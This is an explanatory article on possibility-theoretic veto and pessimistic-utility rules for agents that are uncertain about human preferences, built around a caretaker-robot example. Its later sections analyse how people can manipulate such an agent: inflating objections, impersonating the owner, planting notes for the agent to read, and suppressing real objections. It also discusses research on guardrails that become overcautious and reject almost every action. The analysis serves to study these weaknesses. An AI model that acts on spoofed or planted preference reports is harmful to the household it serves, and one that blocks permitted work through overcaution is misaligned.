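# Strategic manipulation of possibility assessments over human preferences

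## How an agent comes to veto an action that one possible preference disapproves of

Strategic manipulation of possibility assessments over human preferences means changing how plausible a human preference looks to an automated agent in order to change what the agent does. Some agents act for people without knowing exactly what those people want, and handle this uncertainty cautiously by rejecting any action that a sufficiently possible human preference disapproves of. Anyone who can make a disapproving preference look possible enough can therefore stop such an agent from acting, or rule out other actions until it picks a particular one. The rejection rule comes from possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory. How people might exploit it is partly a question for social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions) and partly one for computer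 security.

It helps to start with an agent that nobody is lying to. Suppose a caretaker robot looks after a garden while the household is away. It can cut the hedge, paint the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing is its default action, the thing it falls back on when it has rejected everything else. It keeps four hypotheses about what the household wants. Each one is a preference model, written ω, which gives every action a a value u_ω(a) between 0 and 1. Each model also has a possibility degree π(ω), which runs from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible). How an agent gets these degrees from what people tell it is a separate matter, so for now they are simply given. The numbers are made up:

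| Preference model | Degree π(ω) | Cut the hedge | Paint the fence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁: wants a tidy garden | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ω₂: likes tidiness, less strongly | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ω₃: treasures the hedge as it grows | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ω₄: hates painted wood | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A degree of 1 means that nothing the robot knows counts against ω₁. Several models could have degree 1 at once, so having that degree doesn't make ω₁ certain.

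### Possibility, necessity and probability

Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in 1978 as an extension of his work on fuzzy sets. It describes an event with two numbers, where probability theory uses one. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) gives the standard definitions of both. The possibility of an event A, written Π(A), is the highest degree of possibility of any model in A. The necessity of A is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), which measures how firmly A is established.

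The claim that the household would value a cut hedge at 0.8 or more has possibility 1, because models ω₁ and ω₄ fit it. The most possible model that doesn't fit is ω₂, with degree 0.6, so the claim's necessity is only 0.4, which means it is rather weakly established. The probability of a claim determines the probability of its denial, but a claim and its denial can both have possibility 1. This is how the theory represents not knowing which is true.

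The other big difference is that possibility degrees, unlike probabilities, don't add up. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) describes this as optimisation replacing integration, where the possibility of an event is the maximum over its members. If the caretaker's designer splits ω₃ into ten slightly different models of people who treasure the hedge, each with degree 0.2, the possibility that the household hates a cut hedge is still 0.2. If the designer had instead treated the degrees as weights and rescaled them to sum to 1, the split would have raised the weight on hedge lovers from about 11% to about 54%, just for describing the same worry in more detail. Total ignorance is also easy to write down (every model gets degree 1), whereas a uniform probability distribution depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses.

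### The veto rule

The veto rule needs two thresholds. The first defines disapproval. For example, a model might count as disapproving of an action if it gives the action a value below 0.3. The second, θ, sets how possible a disapproving model must be to block an action, so the agent rejects action a if Π(disapproval of a) ≥ θ.

The agent keeps a only when Π(disapproval of a) < θ. Because N(approval of a) = 1 − Π(disapproval of a), this is equivalent to requiring N(approval of a) > 1 − θ. The evidence must therefore push every disapproving model below θ. It isn't enough that the household possibly approves, or even that the best-supported model approves. An action the agent knows nothing about fails if any model on the list disapproves of it.

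All three of the caretaker's actions pass when θ is 0.5. Only ω₃, whose degree is 0.2, disapproves of cutting the hedge, so the necessity of approval is 0.8. Only ω₄ disapproves of painting the fence, so the necessity of approval for that action is 0.9. No model disapproves of doing nothing.

### Pessimistic utility, the graded form

The veto leaves the caretaker with three permitted actions and no way to choose among them. A graded version of the same idea ranks them. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed it as a counterpart to the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it now goes by the name of pessimistic utility. In the notation used here it is

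V(a) = min over ω of max(1 − π(ω), u_ω(a)).

The term 1 − π(ω) sets a floor on what each model contributes to an action's score. A model with degree 0.2 cannot lower the score below 0.8, however low a value it gives the action, while a fully possible model has a floor of 0 and can lower the score to 0. ω₃ gives the hedge a value of 0.1, but its floor is 0.8, so it contributes 0.8. The other three models contribute 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, so V(hedge) is the lowest of the four, 0.7. The fence gets contributions of 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so it scores 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0.4, so the robot cuts the hedge, which has the highest score.

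V(a) falls below a level t exactly when at least one model has both a value and a floor below t, and a floor below t means a degree above 1 − t. Requiring a score of at least t is therefore a veto with t as the disapproval line and 1 − t as the possibility threshold (up to a strict inequality). In the graded form, choosing t sets both thresholds, while the plain veto lets the designer set them separately, as with the caretaker's 0.3 and 0.5.

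Now suppose the robot knows nothing and all four models have degree 1. Every floor drops to 0, and V(a) is the lowest value that any model gives. Dubois and Prade point out that this is the statistician Abraham Wald's criterion, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The hedge and the fence both score 0.1 and doing nothing still scores 0.4, so the robot leaves the garden alone. When the robot has some knowledge, the rule is less cautious than Wald's. Amgoud and Prade (2012) explain in *Using arguments for making decisions* that it depends on the worst plausible consequence and neglects extremely unusual ones.

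Dubois and Prade wrote about uncertainty over the state of the world, with the decision maker's own preferences known. Here, preference models replace states. The formula stays the same, but the axioms that justify it carry over only if a value of 0.7 means the same amount of satisfaction under every model. When different models represent different people, this condition raises the long-standing problem of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

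### Possibility and value on one scale

The formula takes the larger of 1 − π(ω) and u_ω(a), so it compares possibility with value. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 0.8 need not mean twice as much as 0.4. But someone must still decide whether "this model is only 0.2 possible" ranks above or below "this outcome is worth 0.7".

Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, show that changing the values assigned to outcomes can change which act wins, even when the outcomes keep the same ranking. They take two states of the world, one fully possible and the other with degree 0.5, and four outcomes ranked from best to worst. The first act leads to the best outcome in the fully possible state and the worst in the other. The second act leads to the two middle outcomes. If the four outcomes get the values 0.4, 0.3,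 0.2 and 0.1, the first act wins by 0.4 to 0.3. If they get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the second act wins by 0.7 to 0.6. The less possible state has a floor of 0.5, so its bad outcome affects the first act's score only in the second coding, where every value is above that floor.

Fargier and Perny conclude that the missing information must come from questioning the decision maker. This is demanding for a caretaker robot, so its designer will probably align the two scales by judgment. A poor judgment makes the robot too timid or too bold even before anyone tries to deceive it.

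Some rules avoid the problem. The lifting rules that Fargier and Perny study rank acts by how plausible it is that one does better than another, and never compare possibility with value. On the caretaker's numbers, a rule of this kind also ranks cutting the hedge above painting the fence, because the necessity that cutting the hedge does better is 0.8 and the necessity of the reverse is 0. But such rules take into account only which action does better, not by how much, so they treat a mild disappointment and a disaster the same. That seems a bad trade-off for a rule meant to avoid disasters.

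### Two objections to the rule

Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, object to pessimistic utility even when the scales are right. Suppose one action certainly leads to the worst outcome, while another may lead to the best or the worst, with both outcomes fully possible. Pessimistic utility gives each action 0. Giang and Shenoy call indifference between them unreasonable, which seems right. They trace it to an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which having less information about an outcome can never make an action better. They think the axiom confuses how informative a description is with how good the thing described is. They replace the single score with a pair of numbers, which distinguishes the two actions.

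A defender of the rule can partly answer this objection by breaking ties with an optimistic score, as Amgoud and Prade suggest. That score, the maximum over ω of min(π(ω), u_ω(a)), favours the gamble over the certain loss. But it only helps with exact ties, so an action with a guaranteed value of 0.05 still beats the gamble. I expect the objection to be strongest when the default action isn't safe. If the garden is on fire and every option, including doing nothing, has a fully possible model that gives it 0, the scores are all equal and the rule gives the robot no guidance.

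The second objection is that the framework is tailored to one-shot decisions, as Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) say. Over many repeated decisions, good and bad results tend to average out, which is the usual argument for maximising an expectation instead. A caretaker that faces the same hedge every month for ten years is closer to the repeated case, unless the household cannot recover from one of the bad results.

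### Why a designer might want this much caution

The case for the veto rule starts from situations where the designer has no trustworthy probabilities and some mistakes are severe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give the clearest version of the argument, for a similar rule that uses probabilities. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm works well if most of them agree with the member who is right, but it can hide a real danger if that member is in the minority. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one. Since theories differ in plausibility, Bengio and colleagues consider only sufficiently plausible ones. They prove that, with high probability, the highest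 estimate among these is at least as high as the true risk, provided the plausibility cut-off is low enough relative to the prior probability of the true theory.

The veto rule has a simpler guarantee of the same kind, which follows directly from its definition. If the household's true preference model has a degree of at least θ, the agent will never choose a non-default action that the household disapproves of, however many false models also reach θ. Those false models can only make the household miss opportunities, but there is no limit on how many it can miss.

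Bengio and colleagues measured the effect of this caution in a toy problem. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that included very implausible theories rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With only the leading theories included, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and note that some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data is collected.

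Work on AI assistants by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) supports part of the case. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which only the human knows. The robot can act, do nothing or defer to the human. They prove that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also criticise the usual practice of making annotators pick one of two answers to collect preference data. People who find the answers incomparable may pick differently on different days, and so look irrational to the robot. A possibility distribution can accommodate such people, because two models that rank the answers in opposite ways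 can both have possibility degree 1.

None of this shows that the robot should then take a minimum over models. Benavoli and colleagues come nearest to a veto in their treatment of shutdown, where no amount of task value can outweigh the instruction to shut down. A disapproving model above θ can similarly override the value an action has under other models. They also show that in variants of their game the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. But that robot serves one person and shares that person's utility, unlike a robot serving a household whose members disagree about the hedge.

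There are other ways to make an agent cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world models and can hand decisions to a mentor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends conservative behaviour or human review when preferences are uncertain and safety is at stake. In its example, a network-management model that proposes a route change without knowing whether the operator would approve should perhaps explain the trade-off and ask.

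### Use in practice

No deployed system described in the research literature appears to apply the possibilistic veto rule to human preferences. This is weak evidence about industry, because companies don't always publish how their products make decisions. Some recent alignment methods use related rules. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed (2026) trains language models to do well against the worst case in a set of possible human preferences, but the worst case shapes the training objective and doesn't block individual actions.

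The closest published use of possibility degrees over preference models is in Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (2021), which describes a system that asks a user to compare options and then recommends one. They tested it on simulated users. The system minimises regret rather than applying the veto rule. Regret is the gap between the recommended option and the best option under a given model. In the caretaker's garden, when all four models are fully possible, the maximum regret is 0.4 for cutting the hedge, 0.5 for doing nothing and 0.7 for painting the fence. A regret-minimising robot would therefore cut the hedge, while the pessimistic robot would do nothing.

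## How reports are turned into possibility degrees

The caretaker robot's four possibility degrees could have come from three reports by the owner of the house. Before leaving, the owner reports being 0.8 certain that nobody would mind a cut hedge, 0.9 certain that nobody would mind a painted fence, and 0.4 certain that the household would value a cut hedge at 0.8 or more. The robot converts each report into degrees and then combines the results.

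### From a claim to a degree

When someone claims A with certainty α, every preference model that fits A gets degree 1 and every other model gets 1 − α:

π(ω) = 1 if ω fits A, and 1 − α if it doesn't.

Being certain of A to degree α means that the necessity of A is at least α, so every model outside A has a possibility degree of at most 1 − α. Many sets of degrees satisfy this condition. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, choose the one with the highest degrees, following the principle of minimal specificity, which treats a hypothesis as possible unless the agent knows something against it. Lower degrees would add information that the owner never gave.

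The owner's first claim lowers the possibility degree of ω₃, the only model in which the owner disapproves of cutting the hedge, to 0.2. The second lowers ω₄ to 0.1. The third lowers ω₂ and ω₃ to 0.6, because both assign a cut hedge a value below 0.8. If the robot keeps the lowest degree each model received, the degrees of ω₁ through ω₄ are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as in the garden example.

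A robot starts with every model at degree 1, and claims of this kind can only lower degrees. Someone must therefore tell it, with certainty greater than 1 − θ, that nobody objects before it can act.

When a person claims to object to an action, the claim lowers the degrees of the models that accept the action. It leaves the objecting model's degree unchanged, because that model fits the claim. Whether a false objection lowers the other degrees enough to block the action depends on what the robot does next.

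Dubois and Prade treat statements that say only that something is possible differently, such as a cleaner's remark that the household may well treasure the hedge. They read "B is possible to degree β" as a guarantee that every model in B has at least degree β. Models outside B start at 0, and further evidence of this kind can only raise degrees. They recommend this reading for observations, on the assumption that what nobody has observed is impossible. An agent that treats every "maybe" this way is easier to manipulate, because one person who calls an objection 0.6 possible raises its degree to 0.6, and no later statement of the same kind can lower it.

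### Combining several sources

Conjunctive rules let each source exclude models. The usual ones are triangular norms, or t-norms, which are functions of two degrees. Their result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the sources, never falls when one of the degrees rises, and equals one degree when the other is 1. A source with no information gives every model degree 1, so it has no influence.

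The three common t-norms are the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz rule max(0, a + b − 1). If two people's reports each give a model a possibility degree of 0.4, the combined degree is 0.4 under the minimum, 0.16 under the product, and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

Benferhat and Sossai (2013), in *Merging uncertain knowledge bases in a possibilistic logic framework*, compare the three rules on a mobile robot that uses sonar and a camera to work out whether it is in the corner of a room. The robot is certain of this to degree 0.6 with the minimum, 0.76 with the product and 1 with Łukasiewicz. They call the minimum cautious, Łukasiewicz adventurous and the product a good compromise. But caution is different when the question is whether someone objects, because a rule that reaches certainty quickly is as quick to dismiss objections when the reports are reassuring as it is to dismiss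 reassurance when they are hostile.

The product counts agreement as confirmation, which makes sense only if the sources are independent. Dubois and Prade, in *La fusion d'informations imprécises*, consider independence a more suitable assumption for sensors than for experts, who often share the same knowledge. People who live together share a lot of knowledge too. The assumption fails completely if one person is posing as several.

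Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2013) prove in *A principled analysis of merging operations in possibilistic logic* that, under the product and similar rules, a claim prevails if sources repeat it often enough, unless it contradicts something completely certain. Suppose the owner is 0.7 certain that cutting the hedge is acceptable, so the model in which it is unacceptable has possibility 0.3. An objection with certainty 0.5 gives the model in which it is acceptable a possibility of 0.5. A second copy of the objection lowers that possibility to 0.25 under the product, which is below 0.3, and to 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule. Under the minimum, it stays at 0.5 however many copies arrive.

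A disjunctive rule, usually the maximum, keeps whatever any source leaves possible. Benferhat and Sossai explain that it suits cases where at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. If a robot that waits for its owner's reassurance also consults a postman who has no opinion about the hedge, the postman's report gives every model degree 1. The maximum is then 1 for every model, so the owner's reassurance has no effect. An action is cleared under this rule only if every source denies the objection with a certainty above 1 − θ, so a manipulator can block the action by reporting no opinion.

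### When the reports conflict

Suppose now that the owner says cutting the hedge is acceptable, with certainty 0.7. A neighbour who likes the hedge says, falsely, that the household would object, with certainty 0.9. Two models are enough to see what happens:

| | Objecting model | Accepting model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's report | 0.3 | 1 |
| Neighbour's report | 1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

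The product and the Łukasiewicz rule give the same result here, because each model has degree 1 in one of the reports. Neither model is fully possible in the combined result. The inconsistency degree, K = 1 − max π(ω), measures how far the highest degree falls below 1, and here it is 0.7.

The robot can infer from a high K that the reports clash, but not whose report is wrong. Belhadi, Dubois and colleagues distinguish the consistency of a group from that of its members in *Multiple agent possibilistic logic* (2013), since people who are each perfectly consistent can still contradict one another. Adam and Destercke point out that it may also be that nobody is wrong and the right model is missing from the robot's list.

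The robot can't safely use the combined degrees as they stand. Both are below a threshold of 0.5, so the veto rule would reject nothing. The graded rule fails in the same way. Each model's floor, 1 − π(ω), is at least K, so every action, including setting fire to the hedge, would have a pessimistic utility of at least 0.7. A serious contradiction would therefore make every action look safe.

To avoid this, the robot has to renormalise the degrees so that the highest is 1. It can raise the highest degree to 1 and leave the others unchanged, or divide every degree by the highest. These methods correspond to the two standard ways of updating possibility degrees on new information, which are based on the minimum and the product respectively. Either way, the objecting model rises from 0.3 to 1. The accepting model stays at 0.1 with the first method and rises to 0.33 with the second. The robot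 leaves the hedge alone because the neighbour claimed more certainty than the owner.

This can be useful when people are honest. Adam and Destercke give an example with the same two certainties, where a user hesitantly gives a wrong answer and then contradicts it with more conviction. The inconsistency degree is again 0.7, and the user's true preferences end up among the most plausible. The rule works there because the user is more confident when right, but a manipulator has no reason to keep confidence tied to correctness.

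The choice between the two renormalisations matters more when the objector claims less certainty than the owner. If the neighbour claims only 0.4, the accepting model has degree 0.6 and the objecting model still has 0.3. Raising the top degree to 1 leaves the objection at 0.3, so the robot cuts the hedge. Dividing both degrees by 0.6 raises the objection to 0.5, which is enough for a veto when θ is 0.5.

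Division is also unstable when the conflict is nearly total, and Dubois and Prade warn in their fusion article that the results then become somewhat arbitrary. If the owner claims 0.99 and the neighbour 0.98, division gives the objection a degree of 0.5. If the neighbour claims 0.995 instead, the objection's degree is 1. If both claim complete certainty, every degree is already 0 before division, so division is undefined.

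In that article Dubois and Prade also propose an adaptive rule that moves gradually from conjunctive to disjunctive as conflict grows. They take h = 1 − K as the certainty that both sources are reliable, and give each model the degree max(π∧/h, min(1 − h, π∨)), where π∧ is the conjunctive result and π∨ the disjunctive one. The reports can also be averaged. The table shows the results of all these methods for the hedge, first with the neighbour more certain and then with the two certainties swapped.

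| Method | Objection's degree: neighbour 0.9, owner 0.7 | Objection's degree: neighbour 0.7, owner 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, top raised to 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Conjunctive, divided by top | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average, top raised to 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average, divided by top | 1 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

The objection becomes fully possible under every method when the neighbour is more certain, and it still reaches a threshold of 0.5 in four of the six rows when the owner is more certain. The more cautious methods for handling conflict make the robot less likely to trust the wrong source, but under a veto rule they also favour whoever objects.

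The conflict can also affect actions that nobody disputes. Benferhat and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to a garden. One person claims with certainty 0.6 that cutting the hedge is objectionable, and with certainty 0.5 that painting the fence is fine. Another claims with certainty 0.7 that cutting the hedge is fine. Under the minimum, K is 0.6, and only claims with a certainty above K survive. The robot therefore keeps the second person's claim about the hedge but loses the first person's claim about the fence. After renormalisation, a model in which painting is objectionable has degree 1, although nobody objected to painting. Logicians call this drowning. Someone who wants to stop the painting could therefore start a dispute about the hedge.

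All these rules come from the study of information, where sources disagree because at least one of them is mistaken. Dubois and Prade say their fusion article isn't about combining preferences, for which a compromise can make sense. Reports about what the owner wants are also information. But if the owner wants the hedge cut and the owner's sister wants it left alone, both can report truthfully and still produce a high K. A robot that puts their reports into the same two models will treat an honest disagreement as an error and settle it in favour of whoever sounds more certain. It could avoid this by keeping a separate set of models for each person, but it would then need a way to weigh their wishes against each other.

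### Where a manipulator can enter

A manipulator can influence the degrees, or what the agent does with them, at six points. The table separates users who have a stake in the decision from outsiders who have no legitimate say. It is based on how such an agent would take in information, and a particular product could add or remove some of these points.

| Point of entry | Users with a stake | Outsiders |
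|---|---|---|
| Stated comparisons | Yes, by answering falsely | Only by posing as a user |
| Claimed certainty | Yes, if the agent asks for it | By posing as a user, or through confident wording in text |
| Observed behaviour | Yes, by acting for show | If the agent mistakes them for a user |
| Text the agent reads | Yes | Yes |
| List of models | Sometimes, by suggesting new ones | Sometimes, through text the agent learns from |
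| Threshold and scale | Only with access to the settings | Only by breaking in |

A stated comparison is an answer to a question such as "would you rather have the hedge cut or the fence painted?" It lowers the possibility degree of every model that ranks the two the other way, so one false answer can affect many models. The size of the reduction depends on the certainty attached to the answer. In Adam and Destercke's system, the user can supply this number, perhaps by choosing a phrase from a list, or the analyst can fix it. Fixing it stops people from winning by sounding surer, but it doesn't protect the owner from a false objection. If every report has certainty 0.7, one reassurance and one objection leave both models at 0.3. Renormalisation then raises both to 1, and this tie is enough for a veto.

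Behaviour takes more effort to fake than words, but someone who wants to keep the hedge could still water it every evening in front of the robot, or complain loudly whenever anyone takes out the shears. If the robot treats observations as evidence that can only raise possibility degrees, a short performance could have a lasting effect.

Outsiders can manipulate the assessment most easily through text. An agent that looks for people's wishes in messages, notes and web pages will also read what strangers wrote. A stranger only needs to leave a sentence where the agent will find it, such as a note by the gate saying that the family would be heartbroken to lose the hedge. The agent then has to decide whose wish this is and how certain the writer was. If it judges certainty from the wording, the writer controls the possibility degree it assigns.

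The list of models matters because the robot cannot veto an action on behalf of a preference it has never considered. Someone who gets a new model onto the list may not need to argue for it. If the robot has kept the owner's reports, it can apply them to the new model. For example, the owner's 0.8 certainty that nobody minds a cut hedge gives a possibility of 0.2 to a new model in which someone does mind. If the robot has kept only the possibility degrees, the new model starts at 1. Any model in which someone objects to something nobody has discussed yet also starts at 1, even if the robot has kept the reports.

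Whoever sets θ decides how much reassurance the agent needs. The choice of scale is less conspicuous but can matter as much, because someone has to decide whether "fairly sure" means 0.6 or 0.8, and whether it means the same from two different people. When the sources have no common scale, Benferhat and colleagues rank them and let the first decide, with the second only breaking ties, and they note that social choice theory calls this dictatorship. The shared scale for possibility and value is another such choice, though Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014) assume one in *Nonmonotonic Desires*. In a real product the designer or operator would make these choices, so most users could only exploit them, for example by picking their wording after learning that θ is 0.5 and that "fairly sure" counts as 0.8.

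## How inflated objections block or steer the agent

Suppose the caretaker robot holds its original possibility degrees, 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and is about to cut the hedge. The neighbour would rather it painted the fence, so he tells it that the household may well treasure the hedge, though he doesn't believe this. His remark is an inflated objection, a report that claims stronger or more certain disapproval than the reporter has grounds for. If the robot treats such remarks as guarantees of possibility, a single one could raise the degree of ω₃, the model in which the household treasures the hedge, from 0.2 to 0.7.

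### Steering and blocking

The higher degree lowers ω₃'s floor from 0.8 to 0.3. Cutting the hedge has a value of only 0.1 under ω₃, so its pessimistic utility falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Painting the fence still scores 0.5 and doing nothing 0.4, so the robot paints the fence. The neighbour has steered the robot to the action he wants by lowering the score of the action that ranked above it.

Now suppose a second person wants the robot to leave the whole garden alone, and raises the degree of ω₄, the model in which the human hates painted wood, from 0.1 to 0.8. The fence's score drops to 0.2 and the robot does nothing, so the inflated objection has blocked the robot. The table compares these scores with the ones the robot would get by rescaling the degrees to sum to 1 and using them as weights to average the values.

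| Degrees of ω₃ and ω₄ | Pessimistic utility (hedge / fence / nothing) | Weighted average (hedge / fence / nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.75 / 0.53 / 0.40 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.61 / 0.53 / 0.40 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.65 / 0.43 / 0.40 |

The neighbour raised ω₃ higher than he needed to, since any value above 0.5 puts the fence ahead of the hedge. Raising it only to 0.3 would have changed nothing, because ω₂ already limits the hedge's score to 0.7.

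A robot that never reads remarks as guarantees can still be misled by an inflated objection. Suppose it combines reports by taking the minimum, and the neighbour claims outright, with certainty 0.8, that the household would object to a cut hedge. Every model in which the household accepts a cut hedge drops to 0.2 or lower. Three models then tie for the highest degree at 0.2, and renormalisation raises all three to 1. Cutting the hedge now scores 0.1, so the robot paints the fence instead.

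### Why one inflated degree is enough

The averaging robot cuts the hedge in every row of the table. For the fence to score higher than the hedge, ω₃ would need about 42% of the total weight, but even raising its degree to 1 gives it only 37%. No choice of degrees for ω₃ and ω₄ would make this robot do nothing.

The difference arises because weights have a fixed total and possibility degrees don't. Any weight that ω₃ gains must come from models that like a cut hedge, but its possibility degree can rise while ω₁ stays fully possible. The neighbour therefore only has to argue that the household might not want a tidy garden, rather than that it doesn't.

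The possibility of disapproval also doesn't depend on how many models or people indicate approval, because it is the highest degree of any disapproving model. If the robot treats "may well" remarks as guarantees, a hundred people could tell it that the household may well like a tidy garden, and ω₃ would still be at 0.7.

Averaging also has weak points, including its dependence on the list of models. Splitting ω₃ into ten near-copies, as in the earlier example, gives hedge lovers enough weight to make the averaging robot paint the fence, while the pessimistic robot wouldn't react.

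The other weak point is exaggerated values. Suppose the value scale had no lower end, as when an agent counts losses in money. A value of −2 for the hedge under ω₃ could then pull the hedge's average below an alternative's, even with ω₃ at its honest degree of 0.2. Under pessimistic utility the same exaggeration has no effect, because ω₃'s floor is still 0.8.

A bounded scale limits how much one person can distort an average but doesn't prevent it. If the robot averages the values that n people report between 0 and 1, one person can move an action's score by at most 1/n in either direction, or about 0.03 with 30 people. If the robot takes the minimum instead, one person can lower any action's score to 0, however many others there are, but can't raise it above the lowest value that anyone else reports.

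### What a manipulator cannot do

Raising a model's degree lowers its floor, so it can only lower an action's score or leave it unchanged. A manipulator therefore can't use inflated objections to force through an action that someone else vetoes. If a member of the household really hates painted wood and has said so, the neighbour can't get the fence painted by telling the story about the hedge.

Steering also depends on finding the right model. ω₃ suits the neighbour because it gives a painted fence a middling value of 0.5. If the only model on the list that places a high value on the hedge also gave a painted fence 0.3, raising that model's possibility to 0.7 would lower both actions' scores to 0.3, and the robot would do nothing. To steer the robot towards an action, a manipulator needs models that give low values to every better-scoring rival but an acceptable value to the action itself.

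Blocking the agent is simpler than steering it. With the caretaker's current list, it takes two false objections, because no model on the list describes a household that dislikes both cutting and painting. It takes only one if someone can add a model of a household that wants nobody to touch the garden.

A manipulator who succeeds in blocking an action gains only if they prefer what the robot does instead. People who prefer the status quo benefit most from a veto rule, because the default usually preserves it. Someone who wants change needs the robot's next choice to be the action they want. If the robot's default is to ask the owner, blocking an action may only delay it.

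The default is safer under the plain veto than under pessimistic utility. Under the plain veto, the agent falls back on it no matter who objects. Under pessimistic utility, doing nothing is scored like any other action, so an inflated objection can lower its score too. Suppose we add to the last row of the table a model with degree 0.9 in which either job is acceptable but doing nothing has utility 0.1. The scores become 0.3 for cutting the hedge, 0.2 for the other job and 0.1 for doing nothing, so the robot cuts the hedge even though ω₃ is still at 0.7. A designer who wants a dependable fallback has to exempt it from the scoring.

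### Suppressing a real objection

The reverse attack makes a real objection look impossible. Suppose one member of the household treasures the hedge, but nobody has told the robot about this, so ω₃ still has degree 1. The hedge scores 0.1, and the robot leaves it alone. A gardening firm that charges by the job then sends a message in the owner's name, claiming with certainty 0.8 that nobody would mind. The message lowers ω₃'s degree to 0.2 and raises the hedge's score to 0.7, so the robot cuts the hedge.

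Suppression is probably a more dangerous attack than inflating objections. If an inflated objection blocks the agent, the household is left without a tidy garden. If it steers the agent away from a harmless action, the household loses the difference in value between two acceptable actions. Suppression breaks the one guarantee that the veto rule offers, which holds only while the household's true preference model has a degree of at least θ.

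It is also harder to notice. When the neighbour contradicted the owner's reassurance under the minimum rule, the inconsistency degree K rose to 0.8, so the robot could tell that its sources disagreed. Here the person who loves the hedge hasn't spoken, so the firm contradicts nobody, ω₁ remains fully possible, and K stays at 0.

Changing the threshold θ makes one attack harder and the other easier. With θ at 0.5, a suppressor must claim a certainty above 0.5, and an inflated objection must reach a possibility of 0.5. If θ is lowered to 0.2, the suppressor must claim a certainty above 0.8, but an objection with a possibility of only 0.2 is enough for a veto.

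### When several people inflate at once

Suppose the owner's son most wants the fence painted, the daughter most wants the hedge cut, and each prefers the other's choice to an untouched garden. The son can raise ω₃ to 0.7, and the daughter can raise ω₄ to 0.8.

| | Daughter reports honestly | Daughter inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Son reports honestly | Robot cuts the hedge | Robot cuts the hedge |
| Son inflates | Robot paints the fence | Robot does nothing |

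The son gains by inflating his objection if his sister is honest. She gains nothing by inflating hers if he is honest, but she may do it as a precaution. If he learns of it in time, his best reply is to stay honest and accept the hedge. Each therefore has a reason to object first and make sure the other knows. If they report without seeing each other's answers, both may inflate and end up with the outcome they both like least. This example doesn't settle whether lying helps under other reporting rules.

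The problem grows with the size of the group. If each of m people independently has a 10% chance of inflating an objection to a given action, and one inflated objection is enough to block it, the action remains available with probability 0.9ᵐ. That is about 35% for ten people and 4% for thirty.

### A theorem on giving everyone a veto

So far the minimum has been over models of what a household might want. Taking it over people instead gives each person something like a veto, and there is a formal argument that a cautious group has to do this.

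It adapts a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 for decisions with known probabilities. If the group and each of its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank decisions by adding up its members' utilities. Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier (2015), in *Egalitarian Collective Decision Making under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty*, replace those axioms with the six that Dubois and Prade gave for pessimistic utility. One of the six is risk aversion: a decision whose outcome is better known is never worse. They also assume Pareto unanimity, which means that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, and a set of outcomes rich enough to contain every combination of individual satisfactions. The group must then give each outcome x the value

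min over people i of max(1 − wᵢ, uᵢ(x)),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility and wᵢ is that person's weight.

An example with two people shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose a cut hedge pleases the owner and upsets the owner's sister, and compare it with a gamble between two other outcomes, both fully possible. In the first, the owner is exactly as satisfied as with the cut hedge and the sister has her ideal outcome. In the second, the sister is exactly as satisfied as with the cut hedge and the owner has the ideal outcome. Both people are pessimistic, so each judges the gamble by the outcome that is worse for them and finds it exactly as good as the cut hedge. By unanimity, so must the group. But the group is pessimistic too, so it values the gamble at the worse of the two outcomes. The cut hedge is therefore only as good for the group as the worse of these two outcomes, in each of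 which only one person falls short of their ideal.

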